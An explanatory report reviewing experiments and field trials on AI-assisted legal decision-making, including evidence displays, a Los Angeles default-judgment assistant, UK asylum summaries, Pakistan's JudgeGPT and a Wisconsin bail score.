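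Correct calculations can also mislead, depending on how an expert presents them. Mackor and Prakken, in *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio’s of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events*, discuss evidence whose possible causes are all rare. Suppose one family in 100,000 loses two children to natural causes, and one in a million to a double murder. When two children in a family die, an expert could testify that the deaths are 100,000 times as likely if the mother murdered them as if she didn't, which sounds damning. Another could testify that two natural deaths are ten times as common as a double murder. Either way, the probability of murder is about 9%. Based on two case studies, Mackor and Prakken suspect that comparing the causes directly leads to fewer mistakes.

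An office doesn't need to print any of these numbers. The robbery example is mainly a reason to make sure the display includes the message.

### Scoring the evidence

No published study appears to have tested a two-sided AI display on practising lawyers with real files. The closest experiments used people who were not practising lawyers, or short case summaries instead of real files, and many involved no AI.

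Merely mentioning the other side may not change how professionals weigh the evidence. In *Blindness to alternative scenarios in evidence evaluation* (Rassin, 2010), telling a group of police officers, prosecutors and judges about an alternative suspect did not change their ratings of the evidence against the main suspect. University students did not show the same blindness, so experiments on students may understate the problem.

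Scoring each item forces people to consider the alternative. For *Reducing tunnel vision with a pen‐and‐paper tool* (Rassin, 2018), participants read a case and formed an impression of the suspect's guilt. Some then learned of a scenario in which he was innocent. Others also wrote down how well each piece of evidence fitted each scenario, and this seemed to reduce tunnel vision, the habit of holding on to one theory. However, a later experiment that Rassin co-wrote did not replicate the effect, according to Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*

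The full ACH method did no better in a legal setting. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2021), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students either instructions for ACH or general information about bias. The students read about a suspect and chose six questions to ask from a list of 24, half of which would produce incriminating answers and half exculpatory ones. Both groups preferred the exculpatory questions and gave exculpatory evidence more weight. Because neither group was biased towards guilt, the experiment couldn't show whether ACH reduces that bias. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix, and the average rating for its helpfulness was 57 out of 100.

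Dhami and colleagues also ran a trial with 50 intelligence analysts, half of them trained in ACH. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the untrained ones, and their judgments were less consistent with one another. Most of the untrained group rearranged the text into a similar matrix without being told to, so the two groups may have worked similarly.

The table's orientation may matter. Dhami and colleagues gave 161 university students and staff the same 12 items of evidence about two hypotheses. One group saw the ACH matrix, another saw it turned on its side, with a row for each hypothesis, and a third read plain text. People who counted only supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, while those who considered contrary evidence would choose B.

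| Layout | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| ACH matrix, hypotheses in columns | 62% | 38% |
| Turned matrix, hypotheses in rows | 39% | 61% |
| Text | 67% | 33% |

A row lets the reader finish with one hypothesis before moving to the next, which may be easier than jumping between columns. The task couldn't distinguish people who balanced the evidence from those who counted only the contrary items, so the turned matrix may have encouraged some of them to overcorrect. Turning the matrix also made no difference to how well people responded to changes in the credibility of the evidence. About three-quarters of each group responded correctly.

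Experience may reduce the need for a special layout. When 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets used the ordinary Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) matrix, 66% balanced supporting and contradicting evidence, and 19% relied on supporting evidence alone.

Lenz and colleagues used a real miscarriage of justice to test whether instructions help. In 2000, someone attacked two children in a park in the Dutch town of Schiedam and killed one of them. A court convicted Kees B., but years later another man confessed and DNA confirmed his guilt. In the experiment, 293 current and future German police officers read the original case against Kees B. and then evidence that he could hardly have reached the park in time and would have had at most seven minutes to find the children, commit the crime and escape.

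Some officers started by naming a suspect, and others by reconstructing two possible sequences of events. When they received new evidence, some had to list how it contradicted their first analysis, and others how it supported it. Neither difference affected how guilty they thought the suspect was, and the average rating was between 42 and 45 out of 100 in all four groups. Officers who had worked in criminal investigation rated his guilt about nine points higher than the rest did.

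Officers told to look for contradictions did propose more steps that would test their theory, such as asking colleagues whether Kees B. had left work straight away. But this effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at officers who had followed their instructions properly, and the people who coded the proposals often disagreed about them, so the result is a weak basis for expecting better investigations.

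### Does it matter which side comes first?

A reviewer has to read one side before the other, even in a layout that treats both equally. In *Law and order effects*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues tested whether the order of evidence matters, using 407 law students and a fictional case about the shooting of a taxi driver. The students received two items of evidence, rated the suspect's guilt, then received two more and rated it again. The six groups saw different orders, such as incriminating items first, exculpatory items first, or a mixture each time. Two control groups saw evidence for only one side.

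The later items had more influence than the earlier ones on how likely guilt seemed. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people tend to hold on to their first belief. The order made no difference to how many students would convict.

Earlier research suggests that the first and last pieces of evidence both affect people's judgments. Maegherman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charman and colleagues in which the first item affected how people judged the next one, but the last had more influence on their overall view of guilt. They also cite a German study in which judges who had received more incriminating information before the trial were more likely to convict on the same case file. A reviewer who starts with the software's recommendation is in a similar position to those judges.

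Once people favour one explanation, they tend to judge contrary evidence as less reliable. According to *Elasticity in evaluations of criminal evidence*, this happens more with witness statements than with DNA, because witness statements leave more room for interpretation. A reviewer who already favours guilt can therefore easily dismiss a relative's alibi, wherever it appears on the screen.

### Arguments for both answers

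*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge a language model's answers better after reading arguments for both possible answers. The 192 participants, recruited online, each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then questioned a chatbot and answered again. Half of them read two arguments from the model before the conversation, one for each answer. The researchers told everyone that the model was right most of the time, and chose the questions so that it was right on three of the four.

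| | Read both arguments | Read neither |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 73% | 69% |
| Typical increase in the odds given to the model's answer | 2.9 times | 5 times |
| Brier score (error in stated probabilities, lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

The difference in correct answers was not statistically significant. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting all of the model's answers.

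On questions where the model was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it rests on one question per participant, so the result needs replication. It is still the most encouraging result for two-sided displays, because a reviewer's main job is to catch wrong answers.

Participants still missed most of the model's mistakes. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had produced arguments for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. They had no case file to check its replies against, and the models dated from 2023. A lawyer with the source documents might catch more mistakes.

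The second experiment did let people check sources, but it didn't test two-sided arguments. The researchers gave 106 freelancers 48 questions, with GPT-4's answer to each and about 20 minutes for online research. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's list of things to look up. Those with the list got 73% right, against 74% for the others, an insignificant difference. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would be useful.

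Ten people who worked without AI also got 73% right. In both groups that saw GPT-4's answers, people became more confident in those answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. They may have taken each detail that checked out as a sign that the whole answer was right. Telling a lawyer to "check the file" after showing them a recommendation could have the same effect, since even a wrong recommendation usually contains many correct details.

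Leaving out the recommendation has had better results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a display that shows the evidence for and against each hypothesis. It scores each item by its "weight of evidence", the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is positive for supporting evidence and negative for contrary evidence. The scores of independent items can be added. In the robbery case, with base-10 logarithms, the line-up would score +1.0, the jacket +0.6 and the message −1.3. The total of +0.3 corresponds to odds of 2 to 1.

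In their experiments, this display led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the AI than either a recommendation or an explanation alone. Under-reliance, where people fail to follow the AI when it is right, was slightly higher than with the recommendation. In a legal office, this could mean that reviewers confirm fewer wrong decisions but overturn a few more correct ones.

### The trouble with equal columns

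Two columns of the same size can make the two sides look equally strong. If the police have DNA, clear video and the stolen money, software instructed to argue for the defence can still fill half the screen. Recchia and colleagues found signs of this problem. People who had read both arguments gave less weight to the model's answer, although it was usually right, and their probability estimates were less accurate. The harm would probably be greater in an office whose software is right 97% of the time, because nearly all the extra doubt would be about correct dispositions.

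But a single column suggests there is nothing to say for the other side, and in the robbery case, leaving that side out raised the apparent probability of guilt from 67% to 98%. Recchia and colleagues also found that the doubt added by showing both sides didn't reduce accuracy when the model was right. However, they cite an experiment by Kenton and colleagues in which weak language models acting as judges made better decisions after reading both sides when the original answer was wrong, but worse ones when it was right.

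The case for showing evidence for both sides is strongest for criminal charges. The defence evidence doesn't have to be as strong as the prosecution's, because a reasonable doubt is enough to prevent a conviction. In a civil claim, the more likely account wins, so a weak argument that looks strong can more easily change the result.

The software could search equally thoroughly for evidence on both sides without giving them equal space. If it finds nothing for one side, it could show only the evidence trail's note of what it searched in that column.

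## Do cited sources and explanations make review more accurate?

Showing a reviewer the right evidence may not improve the decision, because the reviewer still has to read it and act on it. The most detailed legal test of this so far is a trial of the software assistant for the Los Angeles court. Before the trial, the researchers measured how many mistakes the court made without the assistant.

### Judgments the court should have refused

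The Los Angeles court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection cases. Defendants respond to only 6% of these lawsuits, so usually nobody points out the mistakes in them. The court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case, estimated from the weekly number of requests and the staff hours available.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes an audit of 188 lawsuits that were brought by companies that buy old debts and ended in default judgments. Three trained law students checked each file independently, and the majority answer counted as correct.

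- 4% of the cases had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late or no proof of who owned the debt.
- In 10%, the company's final request was inconsistent with its complaint, and the court should have reduced the amount.
- 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before getting a judgment.

If 4% of all 30,000 requests had major defects, the court would wrongly grant about 1,200 judgments a year. That figure is rough. The 4% comes from only seven or eight cases out of 188, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%, and the audit covered only debt buyers. Still, the court seems to reject very few requests. In a random sample of 92, it had refused none for the reasons the audit covered, although six had major defects.

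The auditors agreed with each other in 88% of comparisons on whether the company had sued in time, and in 97% on whether it had proved that it owned the debt. Taking the majority view removes some errors, but a few of the answers counted as wrong in the trial may have been defensible.

### The assistant's trial

The assistant checks each file against seven requirements:

- Consistent amounts: the company requests no more than its complaint asked for.
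- Agreement to the debt: the complaint includes a contract, or a statement showing that the defendant used the account.
- Sworn declaration: someone who knows the business records has signed a declaration under penalty of perjury.
- Balance: the complaint gives the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, and sworn evidence supports it.
- Last payment and deadline: sworn evidence supports the alleged date of the last payment, and the company sued within four years of it.
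- Address: sworn evidence supports the debtor's name and last known address in the complaint.
- Chain of title: sworn evidence supports the complaint's list of every company that bought the debt after the lender wrote it off.

The user sees a recommendation and a short explanation for each part of a requirement, and can open the original page with the quoted words highlighted.

The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them an 80-minute training course they had designed with one of the court's research attorneys. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant, in separate rooms. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to 10 minutes for each. Both groups worked through the same checklist of requirements. If a student ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied.

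The analysis compares 204 reviews from each group. On the average requirement, students with the assistant were right about 94% of the time, and those without it about 88%. The exact gain was 5.3 percentage points, a relative improvement of 6.0%. The assistant also cut the time per requirement by 12.8 seconds (25.9%), or about a minute and a half per case.

| Requirement | Correct decisions, without → with assistant | Time saved | Reviews with a defect | Defects caught, without → with assistant |
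|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and deadline | 78% → 88% | 34% | 32 | 91% → 97% |
| Balance | 86% → 95% | 30% | 14 | 79% → 86% |
| Address | 85% → 92% | 31% | 19 | 68% → 63% |
| Chain of title | 88% → 93% | 18% | 6 | 50% → 50% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% → 98% | 7% | 0 | – |
| Sworn declaration | 97% → 99% | 30% | 0 | – |
| Consistent amounts | 90% → 91% | 24% | 18 | 61% → 94% |

The gains in accuracy were statistically significant only for the first three requirements. The time savings were significant for all except chain of title and agreement to the debt.

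### Fewer valid claims rejected

The assistant mostly stopped students from rejecting valid claims. The study reports what share of defects each group caught and what share of its rejections were right, so readers can estimate the number of each kind of error.

On the last payment and deadline, students without the assistant caught 29 of the 32 defects but also rejected about 42 valid claims. Students with it caught 31 defects and rejected about 23 valid claims. Across the three requirements with significant gains, defects caught rose only from 53 to 55 out of 65, while wrong rejections fell from about 93 to about 41.

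This helps the court and the company, since each wrong rejection wastes their time, but it does little for a defendant facing an invalid claim. In reviews of files with a major defect, students without the assistant correctly rejected 8 of 11 and those with it rejected 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The assistant helped defendants more when a company asked for too much money. Students caught 17 of these 18 defects with the assistant and 11 without it. But they also wrongly rejected about five more valid requests with it, so accuracy on this requirement barely changed. The paper's text describes the increase in defects caught as one or two cases, but its table implies six.

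Average accuracy is a poor measure when defects are this rare. The 204 reviews involved 1,428 decisions about requirements, and only 89 of the requirements had a defect. Someone who approved everything would therefore have been right about 94% of the time, which is as often as the students with the assistant and more often than those without it. But the students with the assistant caught about 75 of the 89 defects, while someone who approved everything would have caught none.

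The court's own staff behave more like the person who approves everything. The students without the assistant rejected far more claims than the court does, perhaps because they had a checklist and more time. If staff rarely reject a valid claim, the assistant can't reduce false reversals much. Its value to the court would then depend on how many more defects it helps staff catch, and the trial had too few defects to measure this reliably. A checklist alone might also help, and the court could introduce one without buying any software.

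The time limit was probably tighter than it looks. Students without the assistant were new to the work, yet they spent about 49 seconds on each requirement, or just under six minutes per case. The rule for unfinished requirements probably affected this slower group more. It would have made them miss some defects they had no time to look for, but also spared them some wrong rejections. A four-minute limit would strengthen both effects.

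### When the assistant was wrong

The assistant was right in 87% to 98% of cases, depending on the requirement, and students caught most of its mistakes. They over-relied on it for several requirements, but only in a few cases each. Its correct recommendations prevented more errors than its wrong ones caused.

Students also overruled the assistant when it was right. Its accuracy implies that it gave roughly 100 wrong recommendations in the 1,428 decisions. If students corrected more than half of these, they accepted about 50 or fewer. The group made about 90 errors in total, so at least 40 or so must have come from rejecting correct recommendations. Citations don't guarantee that a reviewer will interpret the cited page correctly.

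The researchers also tested whether the assistant treated defendants differently by race or sex by replacing the names in 155 files with names typical of different groups. The assistant's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The requirements are mostly factual, which probably leaves less room for such bias than a judgment about someone's character would.

These results come from a single session. A clerk who has opened hundreds of citations and found nearly all of them correct may stop opening them. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court that could show whether this happens.

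### Highlighting and summaries

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* also describes an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

One likely reason is that highlighting keeps the reader in the original document. If the software marks the wrong sentence, the right one may be just below it. A summary is a second text, which a careful reader has to compare with the original.

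British asylum caseworkers, however, reported saving time with AI summaries of interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers given the summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts than a comparison group. This is weaker evidence than the randomised trial in Los Angeles, because the caseworkers recorded their own times and the Home Office chose the offices based on availability.

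The pilot's summaries contained no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. If a summary says that the police visited an applicant's home once, but her written statement mentions two visits, the caseworker might conclude that she changed her story. She may have described both visits in the interview, but the caseworker would have to search the whole transcript to find out.

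Specialists checked every summary in the pilot before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then compared a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. This is reassuring about summaries that a specialist has approved, but it doesn't show whether caseworkers would notice a bad one, because they never received the summaries the specialists had rejected.

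Other evidence from the pilot is thin. The Home Office reports that 23% of survey respondents were not fully confident in the summaries, but that is only about six of 26 people. None of the 11 caseworkers it interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. Their accounts are weak evidence, because a caseworker who doesn't know that a summary left something out can't know that the omission mattered.

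In October 2026, the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reported that specialists had sampled 203 summaries between April and July, after the pilot. Of these, 22% failed a first check, and 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage also failed. Nobody outside the Home Office seems to know exactly what counts as a failure, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the pilot's 9%.

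The bigger change is that specialists checked only about 0.3% of the summaries, according to the Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which also reports that the Home Office extended the tool to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026. The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions and wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, but its figures suggest that the Home Office has largely dropped the safeguard that made the pilot's results reassuring. The Home Office says that trained specialists make the decisions and that it plans to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

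### Feeling informed

Links to the source can also make people overestimate how well they understand a document. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentLens*, tested a tool that presents a court judgment as a summary, a timeline, a table of evidence and a diagram of the court's reasoning. Each item links to the relevant paragraph of the judgment.

Sixteen people in China with no legal training read two 14-page theft judgments, one as an ordinary PDF and one with the tool. They answered five questions about each.

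| | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 14.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Comprehension score, out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.81 |
| Their own rating of their understanding, out of 7 | 3.95 | 5.45 |
| Workload, out of 7 | 4.61 | 2.96 |

With the tool, readers were 28.9% faster, found the task easier and felt they understood much more. Their comprehension scores were also higher, but with only 16 people the difference could be due to chance. The tool may well improve understanding, but the readers' own impression is weak evidence that it does.

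The researchers had checked the tool's facts and links by hand before the experiment, so readers never had to catch a serious mistake. One reader complained that a link could open several passages at once without showing which one mattered. Readers rated the plain PDF higher on average than the tool for ease of verifying information, although 13 of the 16 ranked the tool first for checking sources efficiently.

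After the main experiment, the same people read another judgment with help from DeepSeek, a chatbot. One of them described going back to the PDF as "examining whether the AI's answer was true, not actively analyzing the case". A reviewing lawyer who only checks the software's answer may also miss issues that the answer left out.

### Convincing reasons and checkable ones

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* cites several experiments that found that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. The explanations either showed which parts of the input had influenced the model or explained the recommendation in ordinary prose.

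A language model can write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers. For example, it might write, "The claim is timely because the account records consistently show a payment within the limitation period." This sounds careful, and a busy reviewer may assume that someone has checked the records. The explanation makes the answer more convincing without making it easier to check, because it doesn't identify which records show the payment.

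With a citation such as "Account statement, page 31: last payment on 4 December 2020", the reviewer can open the page in seconds and compare the date with the day the company sued. If the company sued in January 2025 and the software concludes that it met a four-year deadline, the mistake is obvious. Some experiments have found that explanations people can verify reduce over-reliance. The benefit depends on whether the reviewer opens the page and whether the page contains what they need to judge the answer.

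An explanation of the model's general behaviour doesn't offer that kind of check. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 members of the American public to decide whether to grant parole to people whose profiles were based on real criminal records. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI was against an ethnic group. The researchers simulated the recommendations so that they were right half the time, and generated the charts with random numbers.

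Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. Participants agreed with the AI's recommendation in 59% of cases without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that was not significant. This isn't surprising, since a chart of the AI's overall bias doesn't show whether a particular prisoner will reoffend. The chart also made the system significantly harder to use.

The study's main claim is that the chart made decisions fairer. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and White candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points when deciding alone to 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the chart. But each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and gaps measured over fewer decisions tend to be larger by chance.

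By a rough calculation, a participant with no racial bias who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points by luck alone when judging four Black and four White candidates. The gap would be about 19 points with eight of each and about 14 with 16 of each. The reported gaps follow almost the same pattern, so the number of decisions could explain the whole improvement. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation run before the study that the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers would settle the question.

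### Longer traces

A procedural trace can also sound convincing without making an answer easier to check. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues used language models as the overseers in their restaurant experiment, so the results can't show how a lawyer would respond.

A longer trace barely changed how well the models distinguished correct work from flawed work. It mainly shifted their decision boundary, as the defence lawyer did in OBJECTION, and made some models much more likely to reject work.

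When the reviews didn't name the restaurant, the models caught 98.6% of errors with no trace and all of them with a detailed one. On average, the five models wrongly rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no trace and 60% with a detailed one. The most susceptible model's confidence scores also gave no useful warning, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

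Whether this is a good trade depends on the cost of each error. Consider 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed. Without a trace, the models would miss about 7 errors and wrongly reject 195 correct recommendations. With a detailed trace, they would miss none and wrongly reject 300. The trace is worthwhile only if missing an error is about 15 times as bad as rejecting correct work:

(300 − 195) ÷ 7 = 15

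Accepting some wrong rejections might be worthwhile to catch a wrongful criminal charge, but it probably isn't for a routine benefit claim, especially if every rejection delays someone's payment. Naming the restaurant in each review reduced the wrong rejections considerably, so labelling the evidence better would be an easier improvement than providing a longer trace.

A person who reads a long trace might become suspicious, as these models did, or might check less carefully because the checking seems to be done. In a real file, unlike in this experiment, the contrary evidence may also be on a page that neither the software nor the reviewer has opened.

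The law students in Los Angeles changed differently. On the last payment and deadline, those with the assistant caught slightly more defects and rejected far fewer valid claims. This is what an evidence trail is supposed to achieve, because the students had become better at telling defects from valid claims rather than simply more lenient or more suspicious.

### When checking is faster than finding

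Citations save the most time when a fact is hard to find but easy to recognise. The date of last payment may be anywhere in a 55-page file, but anyone can read it once the right page is open. Four requirements in the Los Angeles trial involved this kind of search: the last payment, the balance, the address and the sworn declaration. They had the four largest time savings, between 30% and 34%.

The saving was smaller when there was little to search. Students checking whether the defendant had agreed to the debt usually had to look in only one part of the file, and the assistant saved them just 7%. The saving was also smaller when the reviewer still had to reason after finding the evidence. For the chain of title, the assistant could quote each sale, but the student still had to follow the debt from one company to the next and make sure that no sale was missing.

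Negative findings are much harder to check than positive ones. When the assistant reports that sworn evidence supports an address, the reviewer can open the cited page. A finding that no such evidence exists has no page to cite, so the reviewer can check it completely only by reading the whole file.

Quick checking doesn't help either when the citation is correct but the finding is wrong, as in the debt case with two dates. The reviewer would confirm the date in the complaint within seconds and never see the account statement that contradicts it.

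Some questions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, can't be answered by looking up a source. An asylum caseworker deciding whether an applicant is telling the truth must weigh the whole account. Software can find the relevant passages, which may save a lot of reading, but checking its conclusion on such questions takes about as much thought as reaching one without the software.

An office can use some of the time it saves to look for what the software missed. In Los Angeles, the time saved was about a minute and a half per case, which is enough to look through the account statements for a second date but not to read 55 pages.

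## How far do judges follow a machine's recommendation?

The law students in Los Angeles reviewed files in a single session, and nobody's case depended on their reviews. Two large field trials have involved working judges. In Pakistan, judges received an AI assistant for legal research and drafting, and in Wisconsin, a judge saw a score-based recommendation on whether to require bail.

### An assistant for Pakistan's trial judges

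In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report on JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built with Pakistan's judiciary. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the program searches about 129,000 court opinions and statutes and gives the ten best passages to the model, which writes an answer with footnotes. The judge can open the footnotes to check the law, but they don't lead to the evidence in the judge's case file.

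The trial covered 1,559 judges from 118 district courts, about half of the country's trial judges. All of them had volunteered. The researchers divided them at random into three groups:

| Group | Judges | Training |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT with targeted training | 1,197 | Six lectures on using the tool for court work and checking its answers |
| JudgeGPT with generic training | 180 | A general course on technology and law |
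| No JudgeGPT | 182 | The same general course |

The first group is so large because the national judicial academy wanted more judges to receive the tool together with its training.

Targeted training led judges to use the tool much more than generic training did. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, while those with generic training had sent fewer than 50.

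The third group did not have JudgeGPT, but in a survey about three months after the course, 55% of them said they used GPT or another AI system in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. Targeted training with JudgeGPT raised that share by about 13 percentage points, while generic training with JudgeGPT had no clear effect. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever judges were already using, so its effects could look smaller than they would against no AI.

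### Did the courts decide more cases?

Pakistan's court records count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had joined the first wave of targeted training, in March and April 2024. The median share was about 20%. They estimate that a district with that share resolved 1,848 more cases that year than it would have without the program, which is 6.3% of the average district's total.

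This analysis doesn't compare the three groups, because the records end before the judges with generic training started their course in February 2025. Each district's share of trained judges also depended partly on how many had volunteered. The researchers compared each district with its own past and found little sign of earlier differences, but a district with many volunteers might have been speeding up for other reasons.

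The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If 20% of the judges produce the whole 6.3% rise, each of them must resolve about 32% more cases, or about 36 more a month given the trial average of 115. Judges with targeted training sent only about 22 prompts a month, so each prompt would have to account for more than one extra case. One good template can serve many routine orders, and a judge may share it with colleagues, but the estimate still seems high. So does the claim that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves about $38.50, which rests on the same figure.

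### What the quality measures miss

To check whether faster decisions were worse, Mehmood and colleagues first looked at appeals, which in these records go to other judges in the same trial courts. There were about 19 appeals for every 1,000 resolved cases, and very slightly fewer in districts with more trained judges. That difference was not statistically significant after the strictest corrections, but there was no sign of an increase.

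A low appeal rate can hide many mistakes. If a tenant loses a case she should have won and can't afford to appeal, her case counts as a success on this measure. It will be years before it's clear whether higher courts overturn more of the decisions.

Judges also submitted written opinions from before and after the course, and a language model, GPT-5 mini, compared pairs by the same judge on clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. It rated the later opinion higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training, against 42% for judges without JudgeGPT. The difference was only weakly significant, and the analysis covered just 259 judges.

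Two experienced Pakistani lawyers checked the method on a sample. The model's verdict matched their combined verdict in 71% of pairs, almost as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73%), so the model was a reasonable substitute for a lawyer reading the same two texts.

But the comparison covered only the texts of the judgments. If a judge leaves out a witness who supported the defence, the opinion may read better because it has less conflicting evidence to explain. The model may also have rated prose similar to its own more highly, and a detection tool classed more of the text as AI-generated when judges had used JudgeGPT. The results suggest that JudgeGPT didn't make the writing worse, but they can't show whether more of the judgments were right.

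### Handing over the decision

In JudgeGPT's logs, nearly 60% of the judges' prompts were requests for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the outcome and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge asked it to do substantive work, such as assessing what the right decision was, supplying the reasoning or writing an order with little input from the judge.

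The judges sent about 270,000 prompts, so a fifth would be about 54,000. Mehmood and colleagues nevertheless conclude that judges don't appear to use the tool as an autonomous decision-maker. They may be right, because a judge can ask for a decision only to test their own view and then ignore the answer. The logs record the request, but nobody measured how often judges adopted wrong answers.

Targeted training shifted judges' use of the model towards improving and summarising text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where the model is more likely to invent something. It also seemed to encourage judges to decide first and then use the software to write up the decision. But judges with this training sent more than four times as many prompts as those with generic training, so they could delegate more decisions in total even if delegation made up a smaller share of their prompts.

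### A bail score in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin trial tested a simpler kind of advice, for which researchers could at least partly observe whether decisions turned out well. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed bail hearings in Dane County. The county uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which estimates whether an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, based on their age and criminal history. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The judge received the scores and the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the hearings.

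The analysis covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, and the researchers describe the results as interim. Their counts show how often the judge agreed with the recommendation:

| The PSA recommended | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Either | 69.9% | 75.5% |

In a trial of bail recommendations, showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18. Even after seeing advice to demand cash bail, the judge set a signature bond almost half the time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges shown the recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but the trial's table gives 70% as the rate of agreement when the judge had not seen it.

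The recommendation may matter most when the judge is undecided. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a Dane County hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official in charge called it "a close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation by ordering a signature bond.

### Measuring bail mistakes

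It is hard to tell whether the score improved the judge's decisions, because nobody knows how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Random assignment offers a way round it. The hearings with and without the score should include the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people, exactly that many fewer must pay cash bail unnecessarily:

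change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in signature bonds for people who then behave well)

Suppose that 60 of every 100 people get a signature bond, attend court and commit no crime when the judge doesn't see the score, and 62 do when the judge sees it. Showing the score has then spared two people unnecessary bail, though nobody can identify them. Court records directly show the opposite mistake, which is giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court or commits a crime.

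Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Seeing the recommendation also didn't clearly make the judge better at choosing when to depart from it.

In Dane County, following the PSA every time would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, because more people would have faced cash bail unnecessarily. Llama 3, a language model given the same information about each person, was also harsher than the judge. The PSA's advice was often too severe, so the judge's frequent disagreement with it was useful.

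An overall null result can hide effects that cancel out. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found tentative signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy for either sex, but a score can change who has to pay bail without changing how many mistakes judges make.

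The trial also provides little evidence about how judges differ, because a single judge held all the hearings in the analysis, according to The Good Men Project, an online magazine. The 1,891 cases give a fairly precise picture of that judge, but another might follow the score much more closely. Before the complete results were available, a Dane County memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that from January 2020 the score would be printed for eligible defendants in custody.

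### Judges who beat the algorithm

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, which used the random assignment of bail cases to compare judges' overrides with the algorithm's recommendations. Some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, and others did worse.

To find out why, the researchers collected details from the case reports that could explain the decisions, including aggravating circumstances, homelessness, an out-of-state address and the advice of a pretrial officer. These details improved a model's predictions of the better judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the weaker judges' decisions.

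The better judges were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although that was a poor predictor of misconduct. It seems that both groups looked beyond the score, but the better judges chose more useful information. This explanation is tentative because there were only 62 judges.

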